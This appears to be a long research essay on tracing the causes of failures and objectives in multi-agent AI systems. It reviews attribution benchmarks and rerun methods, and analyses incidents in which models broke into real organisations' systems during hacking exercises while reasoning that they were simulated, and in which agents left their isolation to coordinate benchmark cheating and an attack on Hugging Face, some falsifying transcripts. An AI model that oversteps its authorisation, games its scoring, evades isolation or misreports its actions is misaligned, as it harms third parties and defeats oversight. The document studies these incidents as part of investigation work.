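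The Who&When benchmark defined the problem in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, annotators marked the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent responsible for it. Shah puts the best accuracy reported with the benchmark for identifying that step at about 14%.

Accuracy has improved considerably since then. The table shows results from 2026, though the researchers did not all use the same subset of runs.

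| Method | Shorter, automatically generated runs | Longer, hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Five commercial models, prompted directly** (Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*) | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| **Average of six models reasoning over a graph of dependencies** (Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*) | 45% | 21% |
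| **A classifier trained on a model's internal signals** (Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*) | 45% | 33% |

The *DCFA* method prompts a model to imagine correcting a step and to simulate what would follow. The paper describes this as "counterfactual-inspired", which is accurate because nobody runs the corrected version.

Models are much better at naming the agent than the step. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the hand-crafted runs and the right step in 36%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an even wider gap for the older GPT-4o, with 59.8% for agents and 6.9% for steps. A run has far fewer agents than steps, so a model can easily blame the right agent for the wrong reason.

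*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids relying on annotators' opinions. It exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, injects one error and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known error. On the text runs, Jin and colleagues found that prompted models identified the right step between 21% and 64% of the time, while their trained classifier reached 91%.

A high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a method can trace causes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scored each step separately, so it couldn't check a step against the rest of the run. It still found 95% to 100% of the injected errors in the two systems that record the agent's reasoning. In one of these systems, the steps after the injected error had no written reasoning. Xu and Gao fine-tuned judges on this system's labels, and these judges scored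 at least 99.7%. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

Injected errors may also differ from the ones agents make on their own. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds, a classifier given only the words of the current turn found 66% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones. Xu and Gao note that the two groups contain different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference.

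### Testing the diagnosis

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and found the annotators' label uncertain in 14. In one run, an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues saw no good reason to blame only one of the two agents.

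One debugging method treats each diagnosis of a failure as a hypothesis. A language model divides the log wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, and proposes a faulty step in each part. It then edits either the plan or the orchestrator's message to a subagent, and the system runs again from there. In one agent framework, the edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes, depending on the tasks. In another framework with different tasks, 49% of failed attempts became successes. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided.

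Several edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair doesn't identify a single cause. An edit can also help by adding information. A more detailed message from the orchestrator might get a subagent past a mistake that began somewhere else, which would make the original message look like the cause.

REFLECT, another method from 2026, has controls that could detect this. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and reruns the agent, and it also tries a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. If the repair works equally well at the wrong step, the diagnosis has little support. Like DoVer, REFLECT does not report how closely its restored runs match the originals.

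Some researchers use reruns only to train models that read logs. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes a model trained on failures that its developers labelled by replaying runs with changes and injecting faults. It outperformed larger commercial models of the time on Who&When by up to 18%. Cha and colleagues trained a model to predict which events a rerun would show to be important. Its top five choices included 93% of the events they were looking for in unfamiliar kinds of trace. These methods can help an investigator decide what to test first, but their answer for a new run is still a prediction. Cha and colleagues also acknowledge that the results they predict depend on the chosen intervention and measure of outcome.

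Shen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between labels and reruns. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 of its own failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the code. Four OpenAI models read the same runs and identified the first mistake in each. At 66% of the steps they identified, the agent's chance of success did not fall. They picked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of their 188 answers.

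These figures don't prove that the models' answers were wrong, because the two methods use different standards. Suppose the agent almost always makes the same mistake at step 10. Its chance of success is already low at step 9, so the mistake barely lowers it, but a correct action at step 10 would still have made the run succeed. Resampling has the same limitation with decisions that are nearly certain.

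The step where the chance of success falls most is also hard to identify reliably. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance declined over several steps without one dominant fall. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure repeatedly, it found the right step only 28% of the time.

The reruns were more useful for deciding when to restart. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the point where a fresh attempt had become clearly better than continuing would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a model had identified would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

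### Making the objective the outcome

DoVer, REFLECT and the benchmarks all concern failures. Chen and colleagues measured what models did with a wrong claim, and Liu and colleagues measured cooperation, which is closer to an objective. None of these studies measured which objective an agent adopted after reading a task message.

A subagent's objective can differ from the result of its actions, so counting lost backups is an unreliable way to test whether it had the objective of deleting old backups. The test would miss a subagent that adopted this objective but then found it lacked permission, and would wrongly include one that deleted backups by accident while trying to close an unused account.

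Shah's software lets the investigator choose the outcome function, so it could score the objective instead. The engineers would need to define the possible objectives before looking at any reruns. They would also need to count "remove stale snapshots" and "delete old backups" as the same objective if the two phrases meant the same thing in that account. They would then classify each rerun from its plans and tool calls, without knowing which version of the history the subagent had received. They could stop most reruns as soon as the objective was clear, before anything was deleted.

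Errors in classification make an effect look smaller. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of each kind of run, deletion rates of 80% and 20% will appear as 74% and 26%, so a difference of 60 points will appear as 48. For this reason, Shah prefers fixed rules to a language model's judgement, but it is hard to write a fixed rule for identifying an aim.

The engineers would also need to rerun the unedited history several times. If the original context leads to deletion in 80% of ordinary runs but 50% of runs restored from the snapshot, the snapshot is missing something, and a comparison with an edited history could be misleading.

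The number of reruns needed depends on the size of the effect. A dozen or so with each version of the context would usually be enough to distinguish 80% from 20%. The engineers would need about 290 reruns with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% by the usual statistical standard. To find the subagent's behavioural objective as well, they would also have to test other storage accounts. Testing four versions of the context on three accounts, 290 times for each combination, would take about 3,500 reruns.

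## Whether an agent's stated reasons show where its objective came from

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text that researchers call the *chain of thought*. When this text is available, reading it takes less time and computation than thousands of reruns. Suppose the subagent in the backup example wrote, just before its first deletion, "The project notes blame old backups, so I'll remove those." That seems to directly answer the user's question.

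People can make three claims about this line. The first is that the subagent wrote it, which engineers can check in the log. The second is that the line is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly reports what led the subagent to act as it did. Engineers can test this by rerunning the subagent from a point before the line, without the note. The third is that writing the line changed what the subagent did next, which engineers can test by replacing the line itself.

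Whether a line is faithful doesn't determine how much it affects what the subagent does. A faithful line can make no difference if the note had already made deletion nearly certain. In another case, the model's dispositions might have led it to the backups anyway, and it might have mentioned the note only because the note was there. That line would be unfaithful, but writing it could still make a large difference by committing the subagent to a plan it would otherwise have dropped.

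### An explanation based on the models' own words

Anthropic published two accounts of the same incidents, about six weeks apart, and changed its explanation after testing what the models had written. During hacking exercises meant to be simulated, several Claude models reached the live internet through a configuration error and broke into real organisations' systems. The model's task in each exercise was to find a hidden piece of information, and it was told in the prompt that it had no internet access.

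Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) explained the intrusions mainly by the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise, which led them to do what the exercise asked. The evidence for this belief was the models' written reasoning. On this account, the objective of attacking those systems came from the assigned task and a wrong statement in the prompt. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

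Some of that reasoning was already hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its planned step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued its way back to the view that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named *motivated reasoning* as a likely factor, meaning the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep a convenient belief. It left open whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

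### Testing the stated belief

Anthropic tested whether evidence of a real internet weakened Mythos 5's belief that the internet was simulated, and whether weakening that belief changed its actions. Both should have happened if Mythos 5 acted because of the belief.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed each tool output from the run individually, without the surrounding context, and judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified an output as real in only three cases, about 1% of actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address the question in 27%.

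This comparison is somewhat uneven, because the copies were answering a direct question while the model in the run was working on a task. The prompt had also told the model that there was no internet, which is a reasonable ground for doubting one realistic-looking output. But that doubt should have faded as the evidence accumulated, and instead it grew. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers just after it had settled on its plan, but in only about 15% some 180 actions later.

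Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was asked. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-ups, and 27% of the time when promised that no operator would read the reply. When it conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Where its answers contradicted each other, they could not all be honest reports of one belief.

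For the second step, Anthropic went back to the point just before the model committed to its plan, added details to the preceding output that pointed to a real system, and restarted the run from there. The added details raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had no clear effect on the share in which it acted outside the test environment, which stayed at about 45%.

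A more explicit edit did change the model's behaviour. When one added line stated that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model abandoned its original course in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

These results contradict the simple version of the July explanation, but the model's belief about whether the situation was real may still have mattered. A model that writes "this might be real" could still consider a simulation much more likely. Hints that the situation was real made no clear difference, while a flat statement that it was real made a large one. An investigator who says that the belief did or didn't matter therefore has to specify which change in the evidence they mean.

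### The agent's own earlier steps

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already been going. To test this, Anthropic restarted the model near harmful actions and inserted a user message reminding it that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

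The reminder was worded the same way each time, so its content can't explain the decline. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. The pattern fits a finding by Chen and colleagues that one model usually adopted a wrong claim when it came from the model's own reasoning, but rarely when the same claim came from an outside source.

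Another possible explanation is that any instruction loses some of its force as more text follows it in the context, no matter who wrote that text. Engineers could test this by putting equally long but irrelevant material after the reminder, like the placebo histories that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose. If the model then stopped 90% of the time, its own steps would be responsible for the decline, but if it stopped 40% of the time, distance would be enough to explain it.

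The content of the intervening steps probably matters too. In a transcript with an earlier reminder, the steps after it continue the original plan, so the model reads a history in which it apparently saw the reminder and ignored it. The model could treat this as a precedent, or as a sign that the reminder doesn't apply.

A message's position can greatly affect its influence, and a lineage record that only lists the message as an input will not show this. In the backup example, an orchestrator might write "don't delete anything" at the start, and the subagent might then spend forty steps measuring old backups and drafting a plan to remove them. The instruction would still be in the context, but the subagent's objective could be explained in large part by text it had written itself, for which the log has no outside sender.

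### When stated reasons pass the test

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different reason for its actions. It wrote that its target was a real company but was part of the exercise. If that reason caused its actions, further evidence that the company was real should not change what it did, but evidence that the company was not part of the exercise should change it substantially.

Both predictions held. In reruns of the unedited transcript, Anthropic found that the model acted against the target about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate at about 67%. A notice from the target that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The effect of the operator's message is weak evidence about the model's reasons, since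 a direct order might stop a model whatever it believed. The difference between the effects of the business record and the notice is stronger evidence.

The model's belief was still poorly founded. Its reasoning questioned who owned the target or had authorised access in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that it had none. A stated reason can therefore identify the right cause even if it is a bad reason.

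The third incident that Anthropic examined in depth, involving an unreleased research model, is the clearest evidence that written reasoning can change what happens next. The model had eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped, which the July account described as encouraging. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic then wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model stopped in every rerun when this text stated that the situation was real, in 14% when it was neutral, and in none when it stated that the internet was simulated.

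Researchers inserted the sentence in these reruns, so the results show how such a sentence affects the model once it is in the reasoning, but not why the model tended to write that the internet was simulated. It reached that conclusion in 75% of replays of its deliberation. A different edit suggests part of the reason. The model had lost contact with its assigned target and had no way to end the task. When Anthropic added an option to end it without penalty if the environment had failed, the model took that option in every rerun, within four turns of discovering the loss. This edit changed only whether the model could stop, although its written deliberation was about whether the internet was real.

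### Asking the agent directly

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people unconnected to its exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model was deliberately given internet access in this case and took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

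In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues compared what the model did with what it said when asked. They took the summary that replaces an agent's earlier history when its context fills up and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment for up to 50 turns or asked it about the target and the scope of the task.

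After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it then attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An investigator who interviews an agent after an incident should therefore be careful with the answers, because a question adds to the context and can produce a judgement that played no part in the agent's behaviour. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. But the result partly depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

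The models often stated no reason that could be checked. Depending on the model, the reasoning explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. But a model that doesn't mention an idea may still have had it. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may reflect what the model had already inferred, and others may be guesses prompted by the question.

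Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made when asked whether the person was real. In one, a model saw that the person's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool and inferred that the person was an AI agent, though a human who used such a tool would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model, including less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

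If the model had made ordinary mistakes, some would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion. The pattern suggests that the conclusion that let the task continue influenced the model's arguments for it. However, the researchers knew the person was real, and bad arguments are easier to notice when one knows their conclusion is false.

### How far to trust each method

Anthropic lists weaknesses in all four of its methods. Models don't always write down everything that affects them. Their answers to follow-up questions change with the phrasing. Edited transcripts may be unrealistic. A rerun keeps the earlier part of the run, so a model may misbehave partly because its history already contains misbehaviour. Language models also graded most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

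The remaining method uses a tool that translates the model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had referred to a simulation. In 44 of them, about 19%, the translation indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt about the simulation. This might be a sign of unspoken doubt, but the translations can include made-up details, and Anthropic calls the evidence weak.

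Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason to be cautious about newer tools, whose results are sensitive to small choices in how an experiment is set up. But experience interpreting a text doesn't ensure that the text reflects what caused the agent's behavior. Anthropic had plenty of that experience in July, yet it corrected its explanation largely by comparing edited transcripts. Rerunning an agent from an edited transcript tests a claim about causal influence more directly than reading the agent's stated reasons does.

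One of Anthropic's automated monitors made much the same mistake as the July account when it reviewed the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning had led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the problem if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. Discarding the reasoning would therefore remove useful evidence along with misleading excuses.

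A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no clear way to verify what models write, but that they could not have understood the incident without reading it. In their 100 scenarios, when the models did not attack, Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If those reasons are faithful, removing the obstacles should make Mythos 5 attack more often but have little effect on Opus 5.

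### Looking for the cause in training

Even a well-tested account of one run does not explain why Mythos 5 was so inclined to reason this way. Anthropic searched the model's training and found no single root cause. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of early episodes in this stage and 2.0% of late ones. If training had been steadily rewarding such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

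Anthropic did find a likely contributor. The company had developed practice tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

To measure the effect of such tasks, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of them. On a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the retrained version 2.8. This is in effect a rerun of training, and good evidence that the extra training reduces biased reasoning on average. But the scores came from 12 simulated scenarios, so they don't show that the same training would have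 prevented the incident.

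## Copying, shared causes and independent invention among agents

Suppose the company in the backup example runs two subagents, A and B, on different parts of its storage. On Monday, A adopts the objective of deleting old backups and mentions it in a status message that B can read. On Tuesday, B adopts the same objective. A reader of the log would probably assume that B got the objective from A.

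That would be *copying*. But both subagents also loaded the team's note identifying old backups as the problem, so they may have a *shared source*, and B might have done the same even if A had never run. They may also have reached the same objective independently, since A and B run the same model on similar tasks, and that model may tend to target backups whenever a storage bill is high, regardless of what is in the notes and messages.

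A *common cause* is one factor that produces two similar events, neither of which caused the other. A shared source is a common cause, and so is the model that both subagents run. A good log records which texts reached both subagents, but not which dispositions they share. Because of those shared dispositions, it may be unsurprising when two copies of one model separately arrive at the same strange plan, though we would call it a coincidence if two people did.

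### Telling the explanations apart

If engineers saved B's context, they can rerun B without A's message, without the team's note, or without either. The table shows how each removal should affect the share of reruns in which B adopts the objective.

| How B came by the objective | Without A's message | Without the note | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied it from A** | falls | stays high | falls |
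| **Took it from the note** | stays high | falls | falls |
| **Either text was enough** | stays high | stays high | falls |
| **Reached it separately** | stays high | stays high | stays high |

Engineers who removed only one text at a time could not tell the last two rows apart. They might conclude that B thought of the plan on its own, even though it had read two texts that each suggested it.

The order of messages can rule out copying, as with Lamport's *happened before* relation, but an order consistent with copying is much weaker evidence that copying occurred. Two copies of a model that would each eventually produce the same plan independently will rarely do so at the same moment, so one will nearly always mention it first. On a busy message board, an investigator can also find an earlier mention of almost anything.

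Matching details are better evidence of copying, provided agents rarely choose them without contact. Suppose subagent B would adopt a plan it read in subagent A's messages 95% of the time, but would also choose to delete old backups in 80% of runs without contact. The match is then only about 1.2 times as likely if B copied as if it didn't. Suppose instead that both subagents chose to delete backups older than 37 days, a cutoff B would choose in only 2% of runs without contact. Copying makes that match nearly 48 times as likely. The 2% has to come from reruns of the same model, because a particular model might often choose a cutoff that looks eccentric to a person.

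### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a research group. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

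About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had similar tasks, and some had identical ones. Agents often understood terse messages that seemed to leave out essential context, and METR suggests this may be because sender and reader were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Nearly anything these agents had in common could therefore plausibly have arisen in each of them independently.

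The investigators traced the interest in Hugging Face back to the agent that had started the board. At about 8:00 on 9 July, the agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face of another model's attempts at similar tasks. It thought the dataset might be useful and posted to the board about getting access. At about 9:40 the next morning, a later agent took up the search, quickly succeeded and announced the result on the board.

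The two events are more than 25 hours apart, and the link between them is partly an inference. The later agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed to report immediately to a third agent, so METR concludes that the third agent had probably given it the assignment. That is reasonable evidence that the later agent was working for someone else, but it doesn't show where the third agent got the idea.

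According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were already trying to fetch material about their tasks from Hugging Face on 8 July and posting requests for it. The report also describes an agent in a training run in May that searched Hugging Face for a missing file because it guessed that the exercise came from there. Several agents therefore seem to have thought of Hugging Face without the post of 9 July.

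The two accounts are compatible if they concern different objectives. Looking for useful material on Hugging Face is obvious enough that many copies of a model could think of it separately. Getting into restricted data there is more specific, and the search for a way to do it may well have started with one agent's post. As in Lee and Bareinboim's example of the two files on a server, the cause depends on how specific the question is.

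### Why hundreds of agents joined

On the morning of 11 July, an agent reported that an attack on Hugging Face had worked, and another agent posted a reproduction. Participation among the agents on the board then rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. This is the best evidence in the incident that messages changed what agents were trying to do. The agents had different tasks and start times, so if each had reached the idea separately, they should have joined at scattered times, depending on how far each had got with its own task. Instead, hundreds changed direction within hours of the same news, and agents that found the board then joined very soon afterwards.

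Evidence about who gave orders is weaker. One agent became the main coordinator of the board's efforts to cheat on the benchmark and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment downstream of this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. It is also somewhat unclear which agents the sample represents, because the web edition, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), labels a chart of assignments as covering 30 "randomly selected downstream agents".

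The figure measures lineage. It doesn't show that the 9 agents would have done something else without the assignment, or that the assignment concerned Hugging Face. The coordinator took part in the attack on Hugging Face but did not lead it. Agents can also share an immediate aim but have different objectives behind it. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs the agents had to break into, while most of the other agents in the attack wanted to find out how the benchmark scored their attempts.

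METR had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **Solutions, or records of other attempts** | 89 |
| **A direct assignment or division of labour** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was also one of the two models in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

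Even if the labels are right, messages may have influenced far more than 25 of the agents. An agent could copy the objective of attacking Hugging Face from the board, then work out its own reason for it, such as that the attack might reveal something about the scorer. Only the reason would appear in the table.

### Impossible tasks and training

Messages from other agents don't explain why so many agents were looking for a way to cheat in the first place. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

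An agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for a way round it. It also runs longer, which gives it more time to come across a message board. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to take part. To separate the two effects, engineers could give agents with solvable and impossible tasks the same amount of time and compare how many in each group used the board.

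Training is another possible common cause. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, but this was outside the scope of their inquiry. OpenAI has since said that it trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents. During training, agents sometimes improvised ways to communicate when they didn't have the official tool, and the training reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply.

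Agents had used an earlier message board until 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system that held it, which erased the messages. By 17:00 on 8 July, agents had begun communicating on a new board. About six hours later, a different agent that didn't know about that board started the main board. These agents can't have learned the idea from the erased messages, so the reappearance of message boards points to the model or its tasks as the cause.

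It does not fully rule out copying, though. According to OpenAI, part of the research model's training took place while agents were using an earlier board. If that training rewarded agents for using the board, a habit that began with messages in the spring could have survived in the model's weights after the messages were gone. In that case, the habit would look like a separate invention in July because the logs of July's runs would not show where it began.

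The company attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. That is plausible, but nobody has reported a test that varied these conditions separately. The most informative test would be to train a version of the model without the collaboration tasks, then give both versions the same impossible tasks and an empty message board.

### Two inventions and a copy

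The investigators had better evidence about a minor convention, the mailbox, a place on the board for messages to one particular agent. An agent set up and announced the first clear example on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever left a message there.

About five hours later, a second agent found the main list of messages too crowded and made what it called an inbox. In its reasoning, the agent noted that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. METR judged this to be a separate invention. That is plausible, especially since the first agent had complained about the same crowding, and two agents running on the same model could easily solve the same problem in the same way.

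Still, the first agent had announced its mailbox on a board that the second agent was reading. METR does not report whether the announcement was in the second agent's context. If it wasn't, the second agent could not have copied the first. If it was, the agent's remark about conventions is only its stated reason, and a rerun without the announcement would be a better test of whether it copied.

The convention then appeared in more places. About seven minutes after one agent created an inbox, another agent inspected it, wrote in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and made its own. The case for copying is much stronger here because the transcript shows the agent reading the inbox, giving its reason and then acting, in that order. This was the earliest clear copy the investigators' search found, but agents may have copied the idea earlier without saying so.

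Agents can be badly wrong about who invented what. The agent that started the main board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently without realising how far its own messages had inspired them. Companies can also use the word "independently" too freely. OpenAI writes that on the night of 9 July, a second agent "independently" gained the same unauthorised access as another had earlier that day. But by METR's account, an agent had posted material around midday for reproducing this kind of access, so the second agent may have had something to copy.

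A shared mistake can also reveal a common source. Many agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. No such check existed, so they can't all have discovered it by observation. METR traces the belief to a published paper about the benchmark, which agents had read. The agent that started the board also passed the belief to the later coordinator. Either the paper or another agent's message could have been enough to give any one agent the belief.

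These conclusions depend on how accurate and complete the records are. About 7% of the transcripts contained some entries that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. To check completeness, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and traced 93 of them to the actions that wrote them. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. The typical error in a test was 12 seconds, but some estimates may be off by hours. An investigator can usually still tell from a single transcript whether an agent read a message before acting on it, but comparisons of timing between agents are less reliable.

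### What posting times can show

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, outsiders could see the posts but not the contexts that produced them. Agents there seemed to found a religion, claim consciousness and declare hostility to humanity. Some people took this as a sign of what agents do when left alone, but the obvious alternative was that people were telling their agents what to post.

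Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from posting times whether a person had influenced an agent. By Li's account, agents checked the site on a regular cycle of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person might prompt one at any hour. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as signs of human influence.

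Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had posted at least five times, as the method requires. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between. Li also looked for the first post on each of six widely reported themes, and found that none came from an author classed as regular. This is weak evidence, because timing could classify only four of the six first authors, and a random pick of four classifiable authors would have about a 51% chance of including no regular ones.

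Irregular posting doesn't necessarily mean that a person prompted the agent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that new posts surged to 148,897 a day on 11 and 12 February, and traces the surge to a change in the platform's instructions. The surge came just after the period Li studied, but an agent whose pace changes with its instructions can post at uneven intervals without being prompted. The paper also describes a cycle of 30 minutes rather than four hours, in which an agent may or may not post, so even a regular cycle can leave irregular gaps between posts.

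Regular posting doesn't rule out human involvement either. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people could post through agent accounts using their own programs, and describes bursts of about 5,000 posts in a minute. People also write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules. If someone wrote a manifesto and had a program post part of it every four hours, Li's method would classify the account as autonomous. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a regular cycle this way.

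Li's main check used a shutdown that followed a security breach. The paper gives its length as 44 hours, although the start and end times it lists are about 68 hours apart. After the shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts under human influence came back first.

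Elsewhere, though, Li reports that 47.9% of active authors were regular in the days after the restart, and attributes this to automatic agents resuming before people did. If either order of return would have counted as support, the shutdown is weak evidence. A quick return also shows only that an owner was paying attention, since the owner could have reconnected the agent and then let it choose its own subjects.

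The link from timing to content is weaker still. Li compared posting regularity with signs of promotion, completed tasks and forced talk about being an AI, and found no significant association (Cramér's V was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li interprets timing and content as separate dimensions of human influence. That may be right, but it means that an account's posting times are almost no help in predicting whether its posts have these features. At best, timing is evidence about what set off a run, much like a parent link. Finding out what caused a post's content would require the agent's context and a rerun without the suspected prompt.

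Shared texts are a better-supported explanation for some of the content. Many agents wrote about "my human", a phrase that Li found in a file of suggestions that Moltbook supplied to agents. Thousands of agents could pick it up there without copying one another or hearing from their owners. After the shutdown, the share of posts containing the phrase fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, which Li attributes to a disruption of the platform's suggestions. Li treats a similar fall in several other themes as evidence that people had been driving them, but the fall alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

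Zerhoudi and colleagues came closer to an experiment by using archived copies of the platform's instruction files to identify six changes over 40 days. Agents fetched these files regularly, so a change reached many of them at about the same time. New hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until the platform made it a step in the agents' checklist. Daily posts fell by half after one redesign. Other things may have changed on the same days, but coincidence is less likely when behaviour shifts after several separate edits. Comparing what agents wrote about before and after each edit would show whether the files also gave them their subjects.

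## Dividing the influence among instructions, files and the model

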